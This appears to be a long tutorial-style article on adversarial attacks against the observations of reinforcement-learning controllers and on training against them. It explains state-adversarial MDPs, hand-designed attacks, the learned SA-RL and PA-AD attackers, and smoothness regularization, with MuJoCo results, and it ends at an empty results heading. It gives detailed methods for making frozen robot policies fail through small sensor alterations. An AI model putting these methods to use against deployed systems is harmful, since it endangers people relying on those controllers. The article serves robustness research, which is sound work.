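# Training reinforcement-learning policies in alternation with learned attackers on their observations

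## The problem: policies that fail when their observations are slightly altered

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts itself to collect more. Controllers trained this way can make simulated robots walk and can play video games well, but many fail when someone slightly alters their inputs, even if the changes are too small for a person to notice. This is a security problem and also a reliability problem, because real sensors are noisy and a deliberate attack shows the worst that noise of a given size could do.

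One defence alternates between training the controller and training a second neural network only to find the most damaging small changes to the controller's observations. How well this can work depends on what the attacker is allowed to change and why the controller fails.

### Policies, rewards and PPO

A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the controller's rule for acting. Given a state $s$ (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities), it assigns a probability to each action $a$ (the torques on its motors). The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of these rewards with later ones discounted, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average return starting from $s$, and the action-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the first action is $a$. A network that estimates either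 function is called a critic.

Most work on alternating training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Each iteration, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lays it out, runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each action (how much better it was than the policy's average in that state), and then updates policy and critic on the batch. The policy update maximizes

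$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Clipping it, typically with $c = 0.2$, removes any gain from moving further, so a single batch cannot move the policy far. Papers on PPO usually write $\epsilon$ for the clip width, but from here on $\epsilon$ means only the attacker's budget, as it does in papers on attacks.

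### Altering the observation and leaving the world alone

The standard model of the setting above is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to it and named the result the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The new ingredient is a perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains every state that the attacker may report when the true state is $s$. One step runs as follows:

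$$\hat s_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot|\hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot|s_t, a_t).$$

The attacker $\nu$ reads the true state and gives the policy under attack, called the victim, a substitute $\hat s_t$. The victim acts on the substitute, but the environment transitions from the true state, which the attacker has not changed. For example, a corrupted GPS reading affects a car's position only when the car steers by it.

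In the robot experiments, $B(s)$ is a small box around the true state, $B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$. The attacker may change every observed number at every step, each by at most the budget $\epsilon$, with no cap on the total change over an episode. The budget applies after the observations are rescaled, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.075 is roughly 7.5 percent of the typical spread of a joint angle. The attacker cannot change the physics, the rewards or the victim's weights, and the victim is no longer learning at test time.

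Earlier work had trained policies against attackers that disturb the robot's motion rather than its observations. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues had a second network apply forces to the robot, for instance a two-dimensional force on the foot of a one-legged hopper. Both networks receive the true state, and their actions together determine the next state. The aim was a policy that still works when friction or mass differs between simulator and reality. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) therefore places the method among defences against changed transitions.

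Pinto and colleagues' robot still has correct information about where it is after being shoved, whereas an SA-MDP victim does not. With the attacker frozen, the robot therefore faces an ordinary MDP, but the SA-MDP victim still has to solve a partially observed problem.

### Two sources of weakness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons why a victim policy fails in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the paper that introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). One is that a neural network can change its output sharply between two nearly identical inputs. The same defect lets adversarial images fool classifiers. To play Pong, for example, a network has to extract the ball's position and velocity from pixels, and a little well-chosen noise makes it extract the wrong ones.

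The policy itself can also be a weakness, even if the network is perfect. Zhang and colleagues show this on a gridworld small enough to solve exactly with a table, without a neural network. The agent starts in one cell and earns +1 on reaching a target, which ends the game. Some cells hold traps that give a reward of −1 each time the agent enters. With no attacker, the optimal policy walks to the target. When the worst-case attacker can shift the observed cell by one in any of the four directions, the same policy walks into a trap repeatedly and never reaches the target. The paper gives the resulting reward as minus infinity, which is correct for an undiscounted sum, but at the stated discount of 0.9 the return could not fall below −10. The policy failed even though every entry in the table was correct, because its route is only good for an agent that knows exactly which cell it is in.

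Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, offer a more homely picture of the same thing. A traveller has to cross a valley by one of two bridges, a short narrow one or a longer wide one. In clear weather the short bridge is the better choice; in thick fog it may not be. What the traveller needs in fog is a different route, and better eyesight on the narrow bridge is not a substitute for it. (In the gridworld there is another way out, since a policy that remembers its past observations can almost cancel the attack.)

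### Attacks designed by hand

Before anyone trained attackers on observations, people wrote them down as formulas. Four of these recur throughout the literature.

Random noise draws each change uniformly from within the budget. The critic attack, introduced by Pattanaik and co-authors in 2018, takes gradient steps on the observation $\hat s$ to minimize $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$, the estimated value in the true state $s$ of the victim's response to $\hat s$. Maximal action difference (MAD) searches $B(s)$ for the observation that most changes the victim's action distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without using value estimates.

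Robust Sarsa (RS) freezes the victim, fits a new $Q$ to its behaviour, and uses that $Q$ in the critic attack. The fitting loss includes a penalty that keeps $Q$ from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because a jagged $Q$ points the attack in useless directions. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests on the one-legged Hopper, an ordinary PPO policy under attack averaged a reward of 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On a simulated humanoid, however, the attack did more damage to the ordinary policy without the penalty.

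Both the critic attack and RS evaluate an action by what would follow if the victim's later observations were unaltered, so neither optimizes a sequence of alterations.

Researchers usually test on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, all rewarded mainly for moving forward. The table gives each robot's state size, the usual budget, and the rewards that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2021 for ordinary PPO policies, averaged over 50 episodes.

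| Task | Numbers in the state | Budget $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 |

RS reduces the natural reward (the reward with no attack) by at least 70 percent on every task. Surprisingly, the critic attack does less harm than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but rewards vary so much between episodes (by more than 1,000 in several cells) that this is weak evidence that the critic attack is less harmful.

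### Why training against the critic attack gave little protection

The obvious defence is to attack the victim during training so that it can adapt. Several groups tried this between 2017 and 2018, mostly with attacks computed from a critic's gradients, and the results were poor. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on Hopper, where ordinary PPO reached a natural reward of 3,168. The policy's natural reward was only 174 when the critic attack ran on half of all training steps, and 6 when it ran on every step.

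Their 2021 rerun went better, so collapse is not inevitable, but a HalfCheetah policy trained against the critic attack learned to withstand that attack and little else. It earned a reward of 5,241 unattacked and 5,440 under the critic attack. Under MAD it earned 1,773, slightly less than a policy with no robust training. Under RS it earned 1,602, up from 489 without robust training but still less than a third of its unattacked reward.

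Part of the explanation is specific to PPO, whose critic estimates $V(s)$ rather than $Q(s,a)$. Without $Q$, the attack searches for the observation $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. But $V(\hat s)$ is the value of actually being in $\hat s$, and the victim is still in $s$. The action it chooses for $\hat s$ may do little harm when taken in $s$, even if $V(\hat s)$ is very low.

The method can also fail with a proper $Q$. The 2020 paper also tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which does learn an action-value critic. On Hopper, training DDPG under constant critic attack lowered its natural reward from 3,302 to 973 and its reward under the strongest of the attacks tried from 606 to 24. A critic that is inaccurate or has misleading gradients still gives the attack a bad direction. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues attributed the general failure to attackers that were too weak for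 the victim to learn anything useful from them. That explanation fits the HalfCheetah results well, but the collapses on Hopper look more like unstable training, which a stronger attacker would not obviously fix.

### Penalizing sudden changes of action

The 2020 paper's own remedy dispenses with attacks on the running victim and works on the network directly. It rests on a bound. Write $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)$ for the value that the victim retains under the worst possible attacker $\nu^*$. Then

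$$\max_{s}\left\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right\} \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\right),$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two action distributions give to any event, and $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|R|$. If the victim acts almost identically on all observations within the budget, the attacker can cost it almost nothing.

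This bound is very loose as a guarantee. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount in the PPO experiments, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while two returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the total variation distance is below about 0.01. It is more useful as a reason to want smooth policies.

The smoothness regularizer acts on that reason. It replaces total variation with the KL divergence, which is easier to compute and bounds it from above, and sums over the states in the training batch:

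$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\right).$$

For PPO's Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, each term is half the squared distance between the two mean actions, weighted by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Adding $\kappa\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ to the loss that PPO minimizes gives SA-PPO, where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the added term. Plain gradient ascent cannot find the inner maximum because the gradient is zero at the starting point $\hat s = s$. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add noise to the gradient steps or minimize an upper bound on the maximum. Neither method needs extra environment steps.

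SA-PPO's inner maximization is the same as the MAD attack, so evaluating it against MAD is close to testing on the training data, and RS is a fairer test. In the 2021 measurements, SA-PPO raised the reward under RS from 268 to 3,412 on Ant and from 489 to 3,283 on HalfCheetah, far above any result from critic-attack training. It also cut HalfCheetah's natural reward from 7,117 to 3,632. On Hopper, natural reward rose slightly at the chosen $\kappa$ but fell to 1,436 at $\kappa = 1$.

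Smoothness can reduce reward that much because a policy that acts alike on similar observations gives up information. The 2020 paper includes a three-state example in which the attacker may report any state as any other. The optimal policy has a value of 100 from every state without an attack, but 0 under attack. A policy that ignores its observation and tosses a coin is perfectly smooth, and its value is 50 with or without an attack.

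The regularizer also compares actions only at one moment. It has no term for where those actions lead, so it does not steer the traveller toward the wider bridge. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute the failure of the 2020 defences against stronger attacks to this gap. The 2020 paper had defined a worst attacker in terms of long-run reward but gave no practical way to build one. ATLA started from the idea that reinforcement learning can train that attacker too if the victim is held fixed.

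## Training an attacker against a fixed policy

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that choosing the most damaging observations for a fixed victim is an ordinary MDP, and they included the result as Lemma 1 of the 2021 ATLA paper. Any algorithm that can train a policy can therefore train an attacker.

### The victim becomes part of the environment

After the attacker replaces the true state $s$ with $\hat s$, the victim samples an action and the environment samples the next state $s'$. If the victim has fixed weights and no memory of earlier observations, the probabilities in both steps depend only on $s$ and $\hat s$. The two steps then combine into one random transition from $s$ to $s'$, so the attacker's problem is an MDP.

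The attacker's MDP has the same states and the same discount as the original. Its actions are also states, because the attacker acts by naming an observation. The transition probabilities combine the victim's choice with the environment's response:

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat s)\, p(s'|s,a).$$

Suppose a victim in a corridor steps left with probability 0.9 when it observes cell 4 and with probability 0.2 when it observes cell 5. The attacker can raise the chance of a left step from 0.2 to 0.9 by reporting cell 4 when the victim is in cell 5. The victim still moves from cell 5, because the attacker changes only the observation.

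The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Writing this down takes a little care, because a reward in an MDP may depend only on the state, the action and the next state, and here the "action" is $\hat s$ rather than the victim's $a$. Lemma 1 therefore averages over the actions that the victim might have taken:

$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s') = -\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)} \qquad \text{for } \hat s \in B(s).$$

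The weight on each $R(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the victim took $a$, given that it observed $\hat s$ and ended up in $s'$.

For any $\hat s$ outside $B(s)$, the attacker receives a large negative constant $C$ instead. In the 2020 proof, $C$ is below both $-R_{\max}$ and $(\gamma R_{\min} - R_{\max})/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the victim's smallest and largest possible rewards. An attacker that breaks the budget once then gets a lower return than one that stays within it, even if the first receives the highest possible attacker reward at every later step and the second always receives the lowest. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, any $C$ below −10 is enough.

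### Why a worst attacker exists

Under mild conditions every MDP has an optimal policy, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic and looks only at the current state. Within the budget, the attacker's return is exactly minus the victim's, so an optimal policy for this MDP is a worst possible attacker for this victim. The same attacker is the worst from every starting state, and it would gain nothing from randomness or from a memory of its own. The value it leaves the victim satisfies

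$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

When the states fit in a table, one can compute $\tilde V$ by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues derived the attacker in their gridworld example from this MDP.

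The argument fails if the victim is still learning, because $\hat p$ then changes while the attacker is trying to exploit it. A victim with memory also breaks it in the form above, since the victim's next action depends on what the attacker reported earlier. The attacker's state would have to include the contents of that memory. (When Zhang and colleagues attacked victims with memory, they gave the attacker a recurrent network too.)

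Frozen weights are a realistic assumption. Gleave, Dennis and co-authors pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that later training cannot introduce new faults. They used the same reduction for two-player games, where the attacker controls an opponent's body but does not alter the victim's observations. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends the existence proof to teams by merging all the attackers into one joint attacker.

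*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general version. Its attacker may alter the true state, the observation, the action and the reward, and the paper splits each time step into four moments, one for each kind of alteration. A deterministic optimal attack exists here too. The attacker doesn't have to minimize the victim's reward. If it earns a point whenever the victim takes a prescribed action, the same method produces an attack that makes the victim imitate a policy the attacker chooses.

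McMahan and colleagues also prove that an attacker can learn an optimal attack from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas finding the victim's best defence against altered observations is NP-hard in general. However, the sample bound depends on the number of states, so it does not guarantee that training will find an optimal attack in reasonable time for a robot whose state is 111 continuous numbers.

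### Planning against step-by-step attacks

The term $\gamma\tilde V(s')$ in the equation above, which distinguishes this attacker from the hand-designed ones, is the discounted value of the next state with the attack still running. A small example without discounting shows the difference.

At state A, the victim can exit and collect 2, or go on to state B. At B, one action earns 5 and the other earns −5. With no attack, the victim goes to B and earns 5. Suppose an attacker can make the victim take either action in either state by choosing what observations to report.

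At A, a step-by-step attacker compares the two actions by the reward that normally follows each, which is 2 for exiting and 5 for going on. It therefore misreports A so that the victim exits and gets 2.

A planning attacker works backwards from B:

$$\tilde V(B) = \min(5, -5) = -5, \qquad \tilde V(A) = \min(2, \tilde V(B)) = -5.$$

At A, the attacker reports the truth. The victim walks to B of its own accord, is misled there by the attacker, and finishes with −5.

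The step-by-step attacker would have done the same damage at B if the victim had reached it, but it made the mistake of blocking the road there. The damage it misses this way can be arbitrarily large. If −5 is replaced with −1,000, the step-by-step attacker still leaves the victim with 2, because its comparison doesn't include that figure.

The critic attack and RS make this comparison. MAD, which ignores value, would push the victim away from its preferred action at A and, in this example, also leave it with 2. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attackers "myopic". It sorts the hand-designed attacks into four types and proves that each type misses the strongest attack in some cases.

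McMahan and colleagues trace attempts to account for future value in hand-designed attacks back to 2017, and credit Tretschk, Oh and Fritz with training a network to compute the alterations in 2018. Lemma 1 later gave such a network a precise target.

### The SA-RL algorithm

Hopper and Ant have continuous states, so a table cannot hold $\tilde V$, and the attacker also does not know the transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore represent the attacker as a neural network $\nu_\phi$ with weights $\phi$ and train it by trial and error. They called the result the "optimal" attack, but it is now usually called SA-RL, a shorter name from Sun and colleagues.

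The inputs are the victim $\pi$, the perturbation set $B$, a number of iterations and a batch size. After initializing $\nu_\phi$ at random, each iteration collects a batch by repeating these steps:

1. Sample a change $\Delta$ from $\nu_\phi(\cdot|s)$. It contains one number for every number in the observation.
2. Project $s + \Delta$ into the budget to obtain $\hat s$. For the box used in the robot experiments, this means clipping each entry to within $\epsilon$ of its true value. On Hopper, where $\epsilon$ is 0.075, a true reading of 0.40 and a sampled change of 0.20 give a reported reading of 0.475.
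3. Let the victim act, by sampling $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$.
4. Run the environment for one step from the true state, and record the victim's reward $r_t$ and the next state $s'$.
5. Store $(s, \Delta, -r_t, s')$, and continue from $s'$.

When the batch is full, PPO updates $\phi$ on it, and the next iteration begins with the improved attacker.

The stored action is $\Delta$ as sampled, before clipping, so clipping counts as part of the environment's response. Clipping also makes the penalty $C$ unnecessary, because it keeps every observation the victim receives within the budget. The averaging in Lemma 1 is not needed either, because $-r_t$ is a single random reward whose average is $\hat R$.

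The attacker has its own critic, which estimates how much damage normally follows from each state. A change to the observation gets a positive advantage when the victim then earns less reward than that estimate predicts. If a small change now makes the victim stumble twenty steps later, the lost reward counts towards that change's advantage, so the attacker learns to plan ahead.

SA-RL does not require PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues also ran it with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience that PPO discards. In the code for the ATLA paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues run the attack as ordinary alternating training with the victim's learning rate set to zero.

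### Why it needs no gradients from the victim

MAD and the critic attack differentiate through the victim's network to find out which way to move $\hat s$. SA-RL never does. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of an episode under the attacker is

$$\prod_t \nu_\phi(\Delta_t|s_t)\;\hat p(s_{t+1}|s_t,\hat s_t),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the clipped observation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the $\nu_\phi$ terms contain $\phi$. The victim sits entirely inside $\hat p$, so it drops out when PPO differentiates. What remains is $\nabla_\phi \log \nu_\phi(\Delta_t|s_t)$, weighted by the advantage, and the attacker can compute that from its own network and the recorded rewards.

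Without gradients, the attacker still needs a good deal of access. It has to read the true state, replace the victim's observation, receive the reward, and train against the victim for many episodes. Someone with a copy of the victim and a simulator can do all this, but someone who can only tamper with the sensors of a robot already at work would find it much harder.

Like SA-RL, the snooping attack of Inkawhich and co-authors (2019) has no access to the victim's gradients. It trains an imitation of the victim from recorded behaviour, computes the alterations on the imitation, and feeds them to the real victim. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ordinary PPO policies, the victim's reward under snooping ranged from 1,637 to 3,668 depending on the task, while under SA-RL it never exceeded 1,086. Training the attacker against the real victim evidently matters more than having a gradient to follow.

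### Results on undefended PPO

RS was the strongest hand-designed attack on these robots, so it is the baseline for the learned attack. The table shows the 2021 results on ordinary PPO policies alongside results from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which tested both attacks on a different set of undefended policies with the same budgets. All figures are average episode rewards, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

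| Task | RS, 2021 | SA-RL, 2021 | RS, 2025 | SA-RL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 636 | 756 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 1,336 | 1,086 | 1,062 | 719 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 | −660 | 1,049 | −213 |
| Ant | 268 | −872 | 1,097 | −1,398 |

SA-RL is the stronger attack in all eight comparisons, but some are more convincing than others. On Walker2d in 2021 the gap is 250 points, while single-episode rewards had a standard deviation of more than 500 under either attack. Zhang and colleagues also kept the strongest of 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers for each victim but the strongest of only 30 RS attackers, which slightly favours SA-RL. Luck and extra attempts might account for much of the Walker2d gap, but they are a poor explanation for the results on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the reward drops by more than 1,100 points and changes sign.

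Since the reward is mainly for forward movement, a robot that stands still collects roughly nothing over an episode, and a large negative total means that it has travelled backwards. Zhang and colleagues show this in frames from the simulator, where the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop moving under RS but run the wrong way under SA-RL.

The attacker makes these victims run backwards, which they were never trained to do, by misreporting their joint angles and velocities at every step. Each reading is off by no more than 15 percent of its typical spread, but the sequence of misreports turns the victim's own reactions into a backward gait. An attack that treats each step separately is unlikely to find such a sequence, because the first few misreports have almost no benefit.

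On Hopper and Walker2d the rewards stay positive, probably because an episode ends when the robot falls and the robot earns a small bonus for every step it stays up. The easy way to do damage is therefore to make the robot fall quickly, which leaves a total slightly above zero, and a step-by-step attack can often do this too. HalfCheetah episodes run to full length whatever the robot does, so an attacker has more to gain from planning.

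SA-RL also lowers the scores of policies trained with the smoothness regularizer. SA-PPO's reward on Ant was 3,412 under RS and 2,511 under SA-RL, and its reward on Walker2d was 3,808 under RS and 2,908 under SA-RL. The attack has since become a standard test. Nakanishi and colleagues used it in 2025 at the four original budgets, and the benchmark library *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses the same budgets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

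### Why "optimal" stands in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 1 shows that the optimal policy of the attacker's MDP is the strongest possible attacker, but PPO may not find that policy. The attacker's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and may be unable to represent it. PPO can also converge to a mediocre attack that no small change improves.

Sun and colleagues make this distinction more formally, calling an attack's *formulation* optimal if every exact solution of its objective is a worst attacker. SA-RL meets this standard, unlike the hand-designed attacks, but the definition doesn't address how close training gets to an exact solution.

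A badly trained attacker makes the victim look safer than it is, because the true worst-case reward can be lower than the reward under any attacker found so far, but never higher. For example, one Hopper policy kept a reward of 636 under the best SA-RL attacker, but later in 2021 Sun and colleagues reduced the same policy's reward to 160 with a different learned attacker, PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL remained the stronger attack, with a reward of −660 compared with −356 under PA-AD, so neither method reliably finds the worst case.

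Some of the shortfall comes from PPO's sensitivity to its settings, so testers train many attackers per victim. The rest has more to do with the size of the search. SA-RL has to choose a change for every number in the observation. The observation has 11 numbers on Hopper and 111 on Ant, and for a victim that sees through a camera it has thousands of pixels.

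## Attacking through the victim's actions: PA-AD

On Ant, an SA-RL attacker has to choose 111 numbers just to mislead a victim that controls 8 motors. In an Atari game, the victim picks one of at most 18 joystick moves. Countless images lead it to the same move, and SA-RL can learn this only by trying them.

Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) to search over the victim's actions instead. A learned network outputs a direction in which to push the victim's behaviour, and a short calculation then finds an observation within the budget that pushes it that way.

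### An altered observation amounts to an altered policy

Someone who watched a robot's movements under an attacker $\nu$, without seeing its observations, could explain them equally well by supposing that the sensors were honest and the robot had a different policy:

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot|s) = \pi(\cdot|\nu(s)).$$

Every attacker that stays within the budget turns the victim into some policy of this kind, called a reachable policy. The attacker's goal is to find the reachable policy that earns the least reward.

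This formulation usefully separates what the attacker must learn from what it can compute. It has to learn from experience how much a changed policy reduces the victim's reward, because that depends only on the environment, whose dynamics it does not know. The effect of a changed observation on the policy depends only on the victim's network, so an attacker with the weights can compute it by differentiation. SA-RL treats the victim and the environment as a single black box and learns about both by trial and error.

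### Why the attacker can push to the limit

The set of reachable policies is hard to compute, but Theorem 4 of the paper rules out most of it. The theorem shows that some worst-case attacker always pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. For example, if the victim chooses among three actions in some state with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the attacker can change these to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or go further in the same direction to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), it can ignore the smaller shift.

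Formally, a reachable policy $\pi'$ lies on the *outermost boundary* if, at every state $s$ and for every $\theta > 0$, no reachable policy has the action distribution

$$\pi'(\cdot|s) + \theta\left[\pi'(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\right].$$

Theorem 4 states that at least one optimal attack lies on this boundary.

The proof uses a lemma that Dadashi and co-authors published in 2019. If a policy changes at only one state, and its action distribution there moves along a straight line, the policy's value only rises, only falls or stays constant. Suppose a worst attacker makes the smaller shift above. That shift cannot leave the victim better off than a truthful report in that state would, because then the attacker would not be the worst. Since the value cannot start rising further along the line, the larger shift does at least as much harm. Repeating the argument at the other states moves the attack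 to the boundary.

The theorem covers mixing action probabilities but not changing the action itself. For example, if an attacker can change a car's steering by up to ten degrees and an obstacle is five degrees to one side, the maximum change steers the car past the obstacle. PA-AD therefore treats victims with continuous actions slightly differently.

### The director and the actor

Sun and colleagues call the learned part of PA-AD the director. It is a policy network $\mu$ that takes the true state $s$ and outputs a request $\hat a$ about the victim's action. The other part, the actor, has no weights to train. (It is unrelated to the "actor" in actor-critic methods.) Given the state and the request, it searches $B(s)$ for the observation that best carries out the request. The allowed requests depend on how the victim chooses its actions.

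Some victims choose at random from a finite list of actions. The request is then a direction in which to shift the action probabilities. It contains one number between −1 and 1 for each action, and these sum to zero because raising one probability must lower others. The actor makes the largest shift it can in exactly that direction:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left\|\pi(\cdot|\hat s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\right\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos\left(\pi(\cdot|\hat s) - \pi(\cdot|s),\ \hat a\right) = 1.$$

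If no permitted observation shifts the probabilities that way, the actor reports the true state.

Other victims always take the action they rate highest. Here the director simply names an action, and the actor tries to give it the widest possible lead over its closest rival:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left[\pi(\hat a|\hat s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a|\hat s)\right].$$

A positive lead means that the victim takes the named action. One victim of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a value for every action and takes the one with the highest value. Sun and colleagues first convert these values into probabilities.

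For robots, whose actions are continuous, the director names a target action and the actor gets the victim as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left\|\pi(\hat s) - \hat a\right\|.$$

Here $\pi(\hat s)$ is the victim's action, or the mean of its Gaussian if the policy is stochastic. Another version matches the victim's whole action distribution to a narrow Gaussian centred on $\hat a$, so it also controls how much the action varies.

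The director trains like an SA-RL attacker, except that it samples a request $\hat a_t$ from $\mu(\cdot|s_t)$, and the actor turns that request into an observation $\hat s_t$ before the victim acts. The director stores $(s_t, \hat a_t, -r_t, s_{t+1})$ and can update its policy with any RL algorithm. The actor's calculation and the victim are both part of the director's environment. The actor looks only one step ahead, but PA-AD can still plan because the director learns from long-run reward.

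For example, suppose a victim observes $x$ and $y$ and outputs the action $a = 2x - y$. In the true state $(1, 1)$, it would choose 1. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move each input anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, so the reachable actions run from $2(0.9) - 1.1 = 0.7$ to $2(1.1) - 0.9 = 1.3$.

Suppose the director requests an action of −1. No permitted observation produces that action, so the actor returns the one that brings the victim closest to it, $(0.9, 1.1)$, and the victim chooses 0.7. An SA-RL attacker would have to learn that lowering $x$ and raising $y$ work together, while the director only has to learn that low actions are bad for the victim in this state. Requesting an impossible action does no harm, because the director's reward depends on what the victim actually did.

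### The optimality theorem

Theorem 7 states that an optimal director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, is a worst possible attacker for the victim.

For victims with stochastic policies, this follows from Theorem 4. Some worst attacker lies on the outermost boundary, and at each state it shifts the victim's action probabilities in some direction. The director can request that direction, and the actor then shifts the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. Each direction has only one furthest reachable point, so the actor produces the same probabilities as the worst attacker.

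When the victim is deterministic, the director selects the action that the worst attacker would have caused. At least one permitted observation causes that action, so an exact actor will find one. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but the same reasoning applies to continuous actions, because the right observation reduces the distance between the victim's action and a reachable target to zero.

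In theory, then, PA-AD and SA-RL are equally strong, and what separates them is how close each gets with limited training.

### What is lost in practice

The actor's search is only approximate. Sun and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and then moves every number in the observation by the full budget, up or down according to the gradient's sign, so it can only reach the corners of the box. In the example above, this gives the right answer when the director specifies −1. If the director specifies 0.85, the observation $(0.95, 1.05)$ would produce exactly that action, but FGSM moves to $(0.9, 1.1)$ and produces 0.7.

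Taking several smaller gradient steps, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD), would solve this but require more computation. *SAJA* (2025), which studies attacks on teams of agents, uses PGD for the actor's search, while *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) still describes PA-AD as using FGSM.

For victims that act at random there is a further approximation. The requirement that the shift point exactly along $\hat a$ is difficult to enforce, so the actor instead maximizes

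$$\left\|\pi(\cdot|\hat s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\right\| + \lambda \cos\left(\pi(\cdot|\hat s) - \pi(\cdot|s),\ \hat a\right).$$

It may now accept a somewhat wrong direction to get a larger shift, and the optimality theorem no longer applies. $\lambda$ seems to matter little. On Pong, the victim scored between −18 and −20 at every tested value from 0.2 to 5. Sun and colleagues report similar stability on Ant and Walker2d, where their figures for $\lambda = 1$ match their main results exactly. But the objective they give for continuous actions contains no $\lambda$, which leaves some doubt about which objective produced the robot results.

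Sun and colleagues argue that these approximations weaken PA-AD less than searching a larger space weakens SA-RL. Their best evidence is MountainCar, a small task with a two-number state and sparse rewards, where the lowest possible score is −200. With equal training, SA-RL brought a DQN victim down to −128 and PA-AD brought it down to −199.45, so PA-AD nearly reached the worst case despite its approximate actor. The size of the observation cannot explain SA-RL's failure here, since there are only two numbers to alter. They attribute PA-AD's success to pushing changes to the limit, which means the director doesn't have to explore small changes that have no effect on the score.

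PA-AD's other disadvantage is that it needs the victim's weights, because its actor differentiates through the victim's network. An attacker without the weights could run PA-AD on an imitation of the victim, as the snooping attack does, but would lose the optimality theorem's guarantee. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method is more useful to defenders than to attackers. A developer training a robust policy always has its weights, so SA-RL's ability to work without them gives it little advantage in alternating training.

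### Results on simulated robots

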